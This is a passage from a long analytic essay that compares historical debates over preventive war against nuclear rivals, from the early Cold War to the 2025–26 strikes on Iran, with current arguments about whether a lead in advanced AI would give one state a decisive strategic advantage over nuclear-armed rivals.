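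Powell later described this motive, in which a state fights once because deterring its rival forever costs too much. Eisenhower was thinking through the possibility of an attack, not proposing one, but he was a careful former general writing privately to his chief diplomat, and he did not dismiss the idea.

President Eisenhower rejected preventive war in 1954. That year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. Eisenhower objected largely because of the aftermath. He asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, with no government and nothing to eat. In August he told reporters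 that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war.

In December 1954, National Security Council planners rejected preventive war in a draft policy, NSC 5440 (National Security Council, 1954). They judged that the Soviet Union could already devastate America's major allies and seriously damage the United States, and that within about five years it would almost certainly be able to deliver a crippling blow. They believed that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and that starting such a war was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. The draft therefore told both to "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". The council kept this sentence when it approved the policy in January 1955. A later council paper again called preventive war unacceptable, including against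 China.

The planners bracketed some of their further reasoning to mark it as still open to discussion. In one bracketed passage, they warned that Soviet leaders might feel forced to start the war themselves if they concluded that the United States meant to attack. Schelling analysed this reciprocal fear four years later.

### Why the United States held back

Historians have several explanations for American restraint, and each fits some years better than others.

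| Military obstacle | 1947 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few American bombs | Severe, with 13 warheads | Smaller, with 299 | Mostly gone |
| Soviet army could occupy Western Europe | Yes | Yes | Probably, against stronger resistance |
| Soviet nuclear retaliation | None | Perhaps five bombs | Devastation of allies and serious damage to the United States |

In 1947 the United States had too few atomic bombs for anyone who knew the stockpile figures to expect a quick victory. That shortage explains little about American restraint after about 1952. The Soviet threat to Western Europe lasted longer, and Harmon's committee, Nitze's group and *Time* all thought it would survive an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. As the American arsenal grew, Soviet nuclear weapons became a further obstacle to striking first.

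Allied opposition mattered partly because early American war plans depended on foreign bases. Gentile notes that under the first plan for a war against the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, bombers would have flown from Britain, Egypt and India. The British government had good reason to refuse to let its bases be used for a war of choice, since Soviet bombers could reach London much more easily than New York.

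*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written at the University of Maryland for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, says that strong moral aversion to starting a war is probably the most important explanation for restraint. The American record offers some support. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war does not prevent anything "except peace", and Nitze's group gave moral reasons as well as military ones. But memoirs tend to flatter their writers, and the United States had burned dozens of Japanese cities a few years earlier, which suggests that Americans objected more to striking first than to killing civilians.

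The strength of this objection is hard to judge because there were always practical reasons not to attack as well. In 1947 and 1950 government advisers thought an attack would fail to protect Europe, so even a leader with no scruples should have refused. The years from 1952 to 1954 are a better test. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that the rearmament begun in late 1950 had by then given the United States a real strategic advantage. He also showed that officials knew the advantage would not last, and that this made them more willing to risk escalation in Korea and elsewhere. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, in *War for Peace* (1990), found that interest in preventive war extended well beyond a few eccentric generals.

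Eisenhower had more bombs and a better air force than Truman had in 1950, yet he still refused to strike first. Scruples, allies and the problem of what to do after a war therefore probably mattered more in 1954 than before. But Soviet bombs could still have destroyed several European capitals, so military caution alone might explain his refusal.

### China, 1963–64

With China, the United States had a second chance to attack a rival that did not yet have the bomb, and this time the American nuclear arsenal was overwhelming. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the decision from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be much harder to contain in Asia, and his officials considered sabotage, raids by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, and air strikes.

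Kennedy wanted Soviet help, or at least consent, for action against China's nuclear programme. He had some reason to hope for it, because China and the Soviet Union had quarrelled bitterly. In July 1963, when Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and played down the danger.

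The case for attacking China weakened further in 1964, when Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia enough to justify the political damage and military risks of preventing it. He reasoned that the United States could already destroy China many times over, and that Chinese leaders would probably be cautious with a small arsenal that an American attack could wipe out. He also thought an attack would only delay the program, since China could rebuild and would hide its work more carefully.

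The limits of American intelligence were another reason for doubt. Analysts were not sure they had found all the important plants, and they expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. The bomb China tested on 16 October 1964 used highly enriched uranium instead, so an attack aimed only at the supposed plutonium plant would have missed the material for it.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone to prevent it. They left open the possibility of acting if the United States and China were already at war, or of acting together with Moscow. Ten days later the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who said that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. The decision came seven weeks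 before an election in which Johnson presented himself as the candidate less likely to start a nuclear war, so an attack would have been politically awkward even if his advisers had favoured it.

In Fearon's model, the United States had little time left to strike first, but its chance of winning a war was not about to fall far, so the expected shift in power was too small to justify a war. The Soviet Union had a more frightening problem in 1969, when its troops were fighting Chinese troops on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration discouraged the idea, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

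### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed and destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders expected the attack to work because the target was a single large building above ground. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. The diplomatic consequences were modest. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid, and the United States delayed a delivery of aircraft to Israel.

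The aftermath is harder to judge. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources and interviews with Iraqi scientists to argue that the attack made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Before 1981 Iraq was acquiring technology that would make a bomb possible, but it had no organised weapons programme with firm political backing. French technicians and international inspectors would have made it difficult to divert plutonium from the reactor unnoticed. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret programme to enrich uranium, which did not require a reactor.

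Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have accused Hamza of exaggerating his own role, so these figures are doubtful. The evidence that the programme became larger and more secret is much better. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found several enrichment projects whose scale surprised Western intelligence agencies.

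Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, ten years later. France never rebuilt the reactor. Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) and found that Saddam had hoped since the late 1970s that nuclear weapons would let him fight a conventional war against Israel. If so, he already wanted a bomb before the raid and might have started a secret programme anyway. On this view, the raid stopped Iraq from using one method of getting a bomb and made it spend a decade on slower ones.

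Both sides could be partly right, since the raid could have delayed a plutonium bomb while making Saddam more determined to build some kind of bomb. Its net effect depends on what he would have done with an intact reactor, and historians cannot determine that from records of what he did after losing it. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and they happened because Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

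RAND concluded that force can usually end a state's nuclear programme permanently only if it also removes the government that wants it, which generally requires an invasion. A strike that only delays the programme may still be worthwhile if the hostile government is likely to fall soon. RAND also expected that no later government would make its programme as easy to destroy as Iraq had. This proved true of Iran but only partly true of Syria, which never rebuilt the secret reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

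### Iran, from June 2025

Iran spread its nuclear work over many sites and put one enrichment plant, Fordow, deep inside a mountain. By June 2025 it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent usual in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material when Israel attacked on 13 June. By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

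Israel and American intelligence described the danger differently. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within months. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Even on Netanyahu's account, no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, so Israel's attack was preventive.

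Israel bombed nuclear sites, missile forces and air defences, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and the enrichment plant at Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel, and Iran also fired at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. Iran's retaliation was far smaller than many people had feared, partly because Israel had already weakened Iran's allies in Lebanon and destroyed many Iranian missile launchers. A ceasefire began on 24 June. By Iranian figures, more than a thousand people had died in Iran.

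President Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The head of the CIA said rebuilding the main sites would take years. In early July, the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

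These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, takes years. A government that wants only a few bombs and still has uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already done nearly all the enrichment work, and might need only a small hidden plant. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, which is harder if its specialists are dead and its laboratories destroyed. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on what happened to the 440.9 kilograms.

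After the attack, nobody outside Iran could be sure where the highly enriched uranium was, though this was the material that had worried the attackers most. It fits into a few dozen containers that a lorry can carry. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the inspectors left. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, believed that much of the stock was still in tunnels at Isfahan. A limited agreement in September on resuming inspections collapsed after Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions, and in November the agency reported that it still could not verify the stock. Foreign governments had to rely on satellites and spies to track uranium that inspectors had regularly measured before the attack.

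If Debs and Monteiro are right about suspicion, this loss of knowledge made a further attack more likely. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran and killed Khamenei on the first day. Iran chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. It fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours as well as at Israel, and almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April.

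The first war may have delayed the programme even though a second followed. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2026, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the June strikes. The attackers also had other aims, including destroying Iran's missiles and, at least in Trump's early statements, changing its government. But any reassurance the June strikes gave the governments that carried them out lasted less than nine months. If a state has to repeat an attack whenever its suspicions return, it has to weigh the harm, risk and expense of the whole series when it decides on the first attack.

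Killing Khamenei did not meet RAND's condition for a lasting result either, because his government survived. The war also killed the man who, according to American intelligence, had kept the weapons programme suspended. His successors have a stronger reason to want a bomb than he had, though they may also have more reason to fear the consequences of being caught building one.

### What larger studies find

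*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if the two had recently fought, if their foreign policies were far apart, or if the country was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that governments would accept serious consequences from attacking if they felt sufficiently threatened.

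This fits the cases above fairly well. Israel had fought Iraq and regarded Iran as a mortal enemy. It explains less well why the United States and the Soviet Union considered attacking China but did not, since both had fought Chinese troops by 1969. Fuhrmann and Kreps got enough cases for statistics by counting serious consideration together with actual attacks, but their results are better evidence of when a government feels threatened than of what makes it order an attack.

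In a second article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the same two political scientists asked whether attacks slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. They found that some had delayed the target's programme but were cautious about expecting similar results elsewhere. Many of the attacks took place during wars already under way, including the raids on heavy water production in Norway during the Second World War and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. In those cases it is hard to separate the effect of the attack from the effects of defeat, occupation or inspections.

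A preventive attack's effect on other countries is also hard to predict. RAND suggests that the 2003 invasion of Iraq may have helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programmes, although Libya had been moving that way for years. Stronger states may instead conclude that they need a nuclear bomb to avoid being attacked next, and that they should hide their work on it better. RAND expects that weaker countries will generally be easier to intimidate.

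A more basic difficulty is that governments do not choose their targets at random. Suppose a determined programme has an 80 per cent chance of producing a bomb, a half-hearted one has a 10 per cent chance, and an attack cuts a determined programme's chance to 40 per cent. If governments attack only the determined programmes, 40 per cent of the countries they attack will get the bomb, compared with 10 per cent of those they leave alone. Someone who compared the two groups would think that attacks make a bomb four times as likely, when they halve the risk.

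The bias can also make attacks look more effective than they are. Suppose attacks have no effect, and governments bomb only weak programmes, 10 per cent of which will produce a bomb, because the strong ones, 80 per cent of which will succeed, are too well hidden or defended. Countries that were attacked will then get the bomb far less often than the others, even though the attacks changed nothing. Statistical controls can reduce these errors only if researchers can measure how determined each government was, and the attackers themselves usually did not know that.

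Lists of attacks also leave out countries that never started a nuclear programme because they expected to be bombed. If the threat of preventive attack works best in such cases, as Debs and Monteiro's theory implies, its successes are the hardest to find. A historian would need to show that a government wanted the bomb, could have built it and gave up the idea out of fear, and few governments record such reasoning.

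## Whether advanced AI would give one state a decisive advantage

Governments that considered bombing a rival's reactors knew roughly what the rival could do with a nuclear weapon. Nobody knows as well what a rival could do with the most advanced AI, so fear of losing an AI race depends on a forecast of what the winner would gain.

The forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide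 variety of tasks. A system could meet the lower standard without changing the military balance, so an announcement that AGI has arrived is weak evidence of who could win a war.

### How the atomic monopoly entered the AI debate

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom illustrated it with the American nuclear monopoly. In the version retold in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, between 1945 and 1949 the United States could have enlarged its arsenal, threatened a nuclear first strike, carried it out if necessary, and become a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single power that runs the world.

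According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom also noted that von Neumann and Russell had both advocated a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union or the threat of one. The mention of a threat is fair to Russell, who wanted an ultimatum. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, attributes to him the view that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage but held back because the moral, economic, political and human consequences of using it were too severe.

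That explanation overstates what the bomb could do. Harmon's committee did not expect an atomic offensive to make the Soviet government surrender. America had an exclusive weapon, but it probably never had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's own standard of world domination. People discussing AI online often miss this distinction. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guessed that America had probably had a decisive advantage and could have kept the Soviets from getting the bomb, and cited von Neumann's opinion as support. But von Neumann's confidence is poor evidence, since he left no known estimate of what an attack would have achieved.

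Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the comparison to a much larger audience with his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays, he wrote that those who have superintelligence would dominate those who don't, a situation unseen since the start of the atomic era. He also proposed that the United States use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He believes it did the same with nuclear weapons by offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to build bombs.

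The historical record offers less support for his proposal. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States had negotiated the text with the Soviet Union. The treaty shows that two rivals can agree to keep a weapon from third parties, but it is a poor precedent for a leading state using a monopoly to impose rules on its main rival. The United States attempted that with the Baruch Plan and failed.

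*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, cites Russell and the Chinese nuclear programme. Both examples show that serious people have considered using force to stop a rival from developing a technology. But for about two years Russell expected that a threat would be enough, and President Johnson decided to let China test its bomb. The Chinese case is evidence that governments will show restraint.

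### What has to happen for a lead to become decisive

The argument that advanced AI would give one state a decisive strategic advantage depends on five claims. AI has to speed up AI research, and the faster research has to turn a small lead into a large one. The leader then has to convert its lead into weapons or economic power, and those weapons have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating. Finally, the lead has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage at 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. That is a significant probability for an outcome of this kind, but well below the certainty with which people often assert it.

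A military advantage large enough to win conventional wars may not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", which could mean either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes him and points out that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear state requires undermining its ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) supposes that a state with AGI might win conventional wars at once, so the remaining question is whether a nuclear rival could still strike back.

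Fearon's model of preventive war assumes that a stronger state can dictate terms, but he doubts that AI would make a state stronger in that sense. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he compares conflicts between states without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. He likens conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stakes may win even if its army is much weaker.

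He gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet which no power can safely invade. America's far larger arsenal has not noticeably helped it stop North Korea's weapons programme. On this view, a state that leads in AI might seize disputed islands or win a proxy war but still be unable to overthrow a nuclear-armed government.

### Whether AI research would feed on itself

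AI researchers write code, design experiments, run them and interpret the results. If AI can do some of this work, research goes faster and yields better AI, which can do more of it. Rendall and colleagues extend this feedback loop to hardware, because AI might also improve chip design and the factories that make chips. They argue that the early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

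The loop has some support among researchers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who put a 50 per cent chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Many have since moved their forecasts earlier. The survey shows what AI experts expect, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly factories, laboratories and armies could adopt new inventions.

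Measures of how much AI research AI already does are easy to misread. For example, the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much of researchers' time coding used to take. Suppose coding took 30 per cent of researchers' time at a laboratory, and AI now writes 90 per cent of the code instantly. This saves 27 per cent of their time, so the laboratory works 1/0.73 = 1.37 times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller, because somebody has to check the code.

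The share of research tasks that AI completes is more informative than a count of lines of code, but neither measures how much longer the same progress would have taken without AI. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. If experiments that need scarce computing power took up half of the original time, AI that did everything else instantly would at most double the speed. A company that rates its own AI's contribution also has to decide who "led" a project on which people and AI both worked.

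### Whether a small lead would widen

If AI speeds up research, a lead that stays the same in months can grow in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with the second six months behind. Each progresses at one unit a year until its AI is good enough to take over most research, and at ten units a year after that. Before the leader reaches that point, it is half a unit ahead. By the time the follower reaches it, the leader has spent six months at the faster rate and is five units ahead, equal to five years of progress at the original rate.

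Aschenbrenner says that a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves rapidly enough, because a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The arithmetic works if progress accelerates greatly and the follower can't copy the leader. But if progress later slows because the easy improvements run out or the supply of chips can't keep up, the follower catches up in capability.

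Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, judged in late 2025 that China was behind the United States in AI, "but not by years". He thought that the gap between Chinese and American laboratories varied a bit over time, and that the Chinese ones would be well placed to follow if an American laboratory built superintelligence. Sam Roggeveen quotes him in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*.

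Test scores are a limited measure of how far one country's AI lags behind another's. They usually cover models that companies have released, and a laboratory may keep a better one for its own research. If a follower trains on the leader's outputs or on material resembling the test, its scores will make it look closer than it is. The lag in scores is also a poor guide to how many copies of a model each country can run. A country that can run a million AI researchers has an advantage over one that can run only a hundred thousand equally good ones. Most importantly, today's lag was measured before AI had taken over most research, so we can use it to estimate how far ahead the leader would start, but not whether the gap would widen.

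### From research to weapons and wealth

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition he considers to have been 20 to 30 years ahead in technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be equally decisive.

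The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War works reasonably well for conventional war. It omits the more than five weeks of bombing before the ground attack, but that bombing also depended on superior technology. The comparison fails for nuclear war because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Iraq had been able to destroy several coalition cities, attacking it would have been dangerous even with better tank sights.

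Turning an idea for a weapon into a working weapon also takes a lot of work. Fearon argues that if an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of design choices, train the forces and persuade organisations with conflicting interests to change how they work. He suspects that the most important military advantage would go to whoever used AI to make their arms industry far more efficient, which depends on politics as much as on AI. CNAS reaches a similar conclusion. AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this would not work.

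Aschenbrenner answers that AI would solve robotics and then build the factories. He thinks growth in the tens of per cent a year is plausible. If two economies began at the same size, and one grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 4 per cent, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after a decade. That would be an enormous advantage in a conventional war. But the American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, which suggests that growth alone can't overcome a nuclear deterrent.

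Better technology might not favour the attacker. Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders more, since attacking troops have to cross open ground and AI would make it easier to find and hit them. He also expects widespread hacking to make commanders on both sides doubt that their own systems will work, which should discourage complicated offensives. But he thinks that if only one state had AI that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications, that state might have a large advantage for a while. He worries about cases such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region. Taiwan is not a nuclear power, so such an attack could succeed without defeating anyone's nuclear deterrent.

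### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

To disarm a nuclear rival, a state leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons before launch, intercept them after launch, or combine the two. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles (many of which were in fact slow drones). If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would still have allowed about three nuclear explosions.

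#### Fearon's case that countermeasures would work

Fearon uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, and he argues that even a very capable system faces limits. Such a system can't predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, so a defender can move its forces at random. It also lacks the information to forecast the outcome of a process with thousands of interacting parts, such as a disarming strike. Sensors, missiles, software and people would all have to work as planned, on the first attempt, against submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons, and nobody could rehearse the strike under real conditions.

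Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets. If its chance of destroying each is 99 per cent and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. The attacker would need a great many tests to tell the two cases apart, so it could believe its chance of success was 90 per cent when it was 37. Fearon thinks AI could not estimate these chances reliably. He cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who goes further and argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally intractable, particularly if the defender adds decoys.

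A threatened state could also change how it delivers its weapons. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because it is concerned about American defences. A state could hide bombs on the seabed, smuggle them into the enemy's cities or keep missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed code tables for its orders. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he adds that such a country might have several more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

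Some of these remedies are dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it is there, but the enemy will then search for it and may treat it as an act of war. Fearon accepts that a scramble to restore deterrence could be costly and risky. He claims only that a state determined to keep its deterrent could probably do so.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that 5 per cent of an arsenal would be enough to deter (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez 2026). A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, puts China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads, of which 5 per cent would be 30. If missile defences stopped 90 per cent of those, three would still arrive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that states have ways to retaliate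 even if a cyberattack disrupts their communications. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed.

#### Pimpale's reply about cost

The best reply is that a disarming strike has been nearly impossible so far because of expense, not physics. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading country's cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, so that it could afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites could look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers, and laser satellites could find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could follow the submarines, and tens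 of thousands of interceptors in orbit could target the missiles that survived the strike. Very accurate low-yield warheads might reduce the dead from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection to striking first.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each extra weapon the other side builds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the contest. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile stayed at $1 million, the advantage would shift to the side building interceptors. The rival could no longer save its deterrent by building more missiles, one of the main responses Fearon expects.

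His numbers don't quite support the example, because a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, the companies would still have to pay for production, which took the other 31 to 51 per cent, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale does expect production savings, since some components are expensive mainly because of testing and design, and he thinks defence contractors have more paperwork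 to automate, but this part of the forecast has the least evidence behind it.

Even if interceptors in orbit were cheap, a defender would need many of them, because they circle the earth and only a few are in position when a missile rises. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. The cost would rise roughly in proportion to the number of missiles a rival launched at once from the same area. Interceptors would still be useful against the few missiles that survived a first strike.

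Pimpale's broader point holds despite these objections. Fearon lists countermeasures a threatened state could take, but it would have to pay for its decoys, submarines and tunnels with an economy that AI had not transformed, while its rival's costs kept falling. Whether the weaker side can afford these countermeasures in time matters more than whether they are possible.

#### Time, and which rival

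If AI progress is gradual, nuclear states can see threats to their forces coming and respond. According to Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapted, but they think people underestimate the obstacles even then. One obstacle is construction time. The Trump administration estimated that its planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, would take three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes as generous. A rival could use those years to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

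The same post argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time, which is valuable only if the state can use it to improve its own AI. China can, so the United States would probably never be sure enough of success to attack it. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, and could slowly lose influence as its economy became obsolete. Countries with small arsenals are more exposed to a disarming strike and to economic pressure. I think judging each country separately is better than a general verdict that deterrence will or won't survive. It also makes the argument for a decisive advantage weakest against China, the rival that AI writers usually worry about.

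A state that leads in AI might get around a rival's nuclear deterrent by building up overwhelming conventional forces and demanding one small concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. Winter-Levy agrees that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion. But nobody, possibly including the rival's own leaders, knows in advance which demand would lead the rival to use nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues object to listing countermeasures at all. They suggest that people trying to foresee how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A threat can indeed be likely even if it is hard to imagine, but the argument applies equally to defences nobody has thought of, particularly if the rival has advanced AI of its own. It is therefore a good reason not to assign a very low probability to a superintelligence disarming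 a nuclear power, but only a weak reason to assign a high one.

### How long a lead would last

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Soviet spies helped to shorten it. Stealing AI could be easier, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, are a computer file, and whoever copies the file has the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with an earlier paper, which argued that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner, the strongest advocate of racing, largely agrees that theft could quickly erase the American lead. In 2024 he called it essentially trivial for China to penetrate American laboratories, and predicted that without much better security it would steal either the key algorithms or the finished system.

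Aschenbrenner replied that laboratories could be locked down against theft. Another reply is that a stolen model still needs chips to run on. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies, so the thief's research would go more slowly even though each copy was just as good. Theft therefore shortens a lead in algorithms more than a lead in hardware. But Aschenbrenner was not confident that America would keep a hardware lead, because he thought that power supply would become the main limit and that China could build power stations faster.

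Some writers expect a lasting lead. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, published in January 2026, describes the winner's monopoly as close to infinite and the result as fatal for the loser. This would follow if the first superintelligence could immediately prevent anyone else from building one, but being first is not enough by itself. The United States built the first atomic bomb, and its monopoly did not last long.

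How long a lead has to last depends on what the leader means to do with it. A missile shield that takes three years to build is no use to a state with a six-month lead, unless AI shortens the construction. A cyberattack that shuts down an enemy's forces might need only days, but a temporary shutdown does not remove the enemy's weapons. Fearon notes that the attacker would have to follow it with bombing or the overthrow of the government. Methods fast enough for a short lead therefore tend to have temporary effects, while more permanent ones take longer than the lead is likely to last. A very large acceleration could change this by letting the leader build in months what now takes years, but that depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

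To keep its lead permanently, a leading state would have to stop its rivals' research. Persuasion or better products might slow them down, but a determined nuclear state would probably have to be forced to stop. A decisive strategic advantage may therefore depend on a willingness to attack, as preserving the atomic monopoly did.

### The bomb and AI as technologies

| | Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Advanced AI |
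|---|---|---|
| Arrival | One test showed that it worked | A series of gradually better systems |
| Purpose | A weapon | A commercial tool with military uses |
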